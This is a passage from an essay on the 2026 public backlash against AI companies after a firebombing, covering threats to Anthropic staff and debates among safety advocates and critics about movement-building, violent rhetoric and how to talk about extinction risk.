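More threats followed the firebombing. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby on April 15. He showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it and said he needed to warn someone that the executive was "going to be killed." The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. That month, another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. His stated grievance was a theft, which suggests that not all threats against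 AI companies come from people frightened by Yudkowsky's writing.

### Transformer's case for a broader movement

On April 27, the AI newsletter Transformer discussed the contrast between the condemnations and the comments. It argued that the safety community had warned of extinction before building a political movement that could use people's fear and anger, and suggested that the firebombing may have been a foreseeable result.

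The article blames the safety movement's insularity. For years, safety advocates wrote long blog posts and met privately with policymakers rather than talking with the public, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. This left the public debate to lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals. A protest in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. Few outsiders would march for one of the movement's demands, that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did too.

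Transformer urges advocates to work with people who are worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said people feel these problems now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The article argues that a mass movement need not be dangerous, because climate campaigners have described enormous stakes for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

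The climate comparison is encouraging but loose. Few climate campaigners say that everyone will be dead within a few years, and the absence of attacks doesn't show that organizing prevented them. The plan is also risky because the new recruits would come from the same public that cheered the firebombing. Some might calm down once they had a petition to circulate, but others might bring their jokes about Molotov cocktails into the movement, and a group that wants millions of members can't screen them all.

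The article also identifies John Sherman as the source of the worst quotation in Tan's essay. After the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement, clips spread from a podcast on which he had called burning down the labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him and said that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

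Tan was therefore right that someone hired to speak for a leading safety group had said this, but the group removed him over it. Sherman had discovered the subject through Yudkowsky's TIME article. He is a documented case of a reader who was moved by the article and later used violent language, although he attacked nobody and now runs a nonprofit.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement around AI risk. He told Transformer that such a movement would probably drop the issue of extinction, and that the demands that attract crowds, such as data center bans, are not necessarily good policy. He would rather protect the experts' credibility. A 2025 poll by Seismic partly supports his worry, as extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The Transformer article cites the same poll as evidence that people worried about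 extinction need allies.

Readers of Transformer raised other objections. One feared that a coalition of left-wing causes would make AI a partisan issue and fail to persuade a Republican administration. Another thought it made little sense to "center the most impacted", as McCoy recommends, when extinction would affect everyone equally. A third, who had tried to join safety organizations, wrote that people who don't accept the doom thinking are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". If that is common, the movement is driving away people who might have questioned its language.

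Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, reached the opposite conclusion from Transformer. According to The AI Daily Brief, he argued that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already speaking about the risks, and may lead to violence. Critch's advice would have done little about the fears of the suspect, Moreno-Gama, because the people he credited with drawing him in all work on AI risk professionally.

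### Changing tone, target or remedy

Some critics want the warnings themselves to stop. Shoshana Weissmann wrote, in a post Zvi quotes, that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity contribute to the violence and that "It has to stop." Someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe could comply only by lying about how large they think the danger is or by not warning people they believe are at risk.

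He isn't necessarily a crank, either. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A rule against mentioning this risk would silence much of the field.

Most of the other proposals don't ask people to change their estimate of the risk. Zvi's are mainly about tone. Besides wanting people to drop "murderer" and "evil", he wants them to stop asking "what did you expect" after an attack and to stop calling violence the inevitable result of letting AI companies continue. He also wants them to stop shouting at opponents and accusing them of bad faith without strong evidence.

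He asks people to give up the insults even if they think they're accurate, so the objection about honesty partly applies here too. But people can stop calling Altman evil without misleading anyone about what AI might do.

Zvi also criticized PauseAI for describing itself as the "peaceful path" and saying that the attack showed why a thriving pause movement was needed. PauseAI may be right that peaceful movements restrain isolated, desperate people, but the claim would be more persuasive from a researcher with nothing to gain. When PauseAI makes it days after a firebombing, it can sound like a warning about what will happen if people don't support PauseAI.

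Zvi reports that the writer Andy Masley urges caution in describing particular people and draws a parallel with how people talk about abortion. In the abortion debate, the Fox News host Bill O'Reilly repeatedly used the phrase "Tiller the baby killer" for George Tiller, a Kansas doctor whom an anti-abortion extremist murdered in 2009. The killer had been involved in extremist circles for years, so O'Reilly may have had no influence on him. But O'Reilly could have argued against abortion just as strongly without a nickname for one doctor. Similarly, a person can argue that nobody should build superhuman AI and leave Altman's character out of the argument.

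Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. This protects the group's reputation but does nothing about people who only read and post. Moreno-Gama, who posted on the separate global organization's forum, was never vetted. Elmore had good reason to expel Stop AI's founders, but doing so left Kirchner with fewer moderate colleagues.

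Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Research summarized by The AI Daily Brief offers some support for this view, since it found that people who think democratic channels work are less likely to favor violence. Rachel Kleinfeld's 2023 review for the Carnegie Endowment found that experiments that made political opponents feel warmer toward each other did not reduce support for violence. If these findings hold for AI, politer language will help less than a believable chance of changing the law. Campaigners cannot create that chance by themselves, because it also depends on what legislators do and how hard AI companies lobby against them.

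Alioto suggested to Shapira that Yudkowsky write "strong deterrent" instead of "airstrike". This wording also would not change the forecast, but it would make the remedy harder to understand.

In July 2026, Abrams, the extremism researcher, asked for less apocalyptic language, mainly from industry leaders. Her examples include Anthropic's call to slow AI development so that humans don't lose control of it, Musk's talk of a "fundamental existential risk" and Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist. She considers it "absolutely necessary" for these leaders to be open about the risks, but wants a narrative based on "facts and not fear".

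If she is objecting to drama, a sincere person can agree with her. She quotes a film trailer in which someone claims to know people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Listeners would have learned more if the speaker had given the estimate and the reasons for it. But she also cites Altman's Senate testimony that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". It is hard to describe a serious danger more mildly than that. Her slogan gives no guidance to someone who thinks the facts themselves are frightening.

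She also wants companies that issue warnings to develop and release their products with matching care, though she doubts that competition will let them. This request is easier to defend than her other one because an executive could meet it without changing the forecast.

### Changes since the attack

PauseAI has changed its language more clearly than any other group. Its later post, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, calls violence "morally wrong". It says the group rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would serve its goals. This answers the complaint that the group's restraint is tactical. The post also rejects the label "doomer", arguing that a pause is achievable, and offers "a vision of hope". It still warns of extinction and quotes Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance within three decades.

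In July, Ellis and colleagues reported that threats had made technology executives reconsider how they talk about their products. But by October, according to Alexander, the warnings from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had become more dire. Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the newer warnings included proposals to coordinate and slow AI progress, so they at least offered frightened listeners a remedy.

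Relations between the two sides did not improve. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of hostile posts in September against former employees and others who warn about AI. The posts accused them of running a paid influence campaign for left-wing causes or for the big AI companies. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the posts, but he is not neutral, since he campaigns for more oversight of AI companies.
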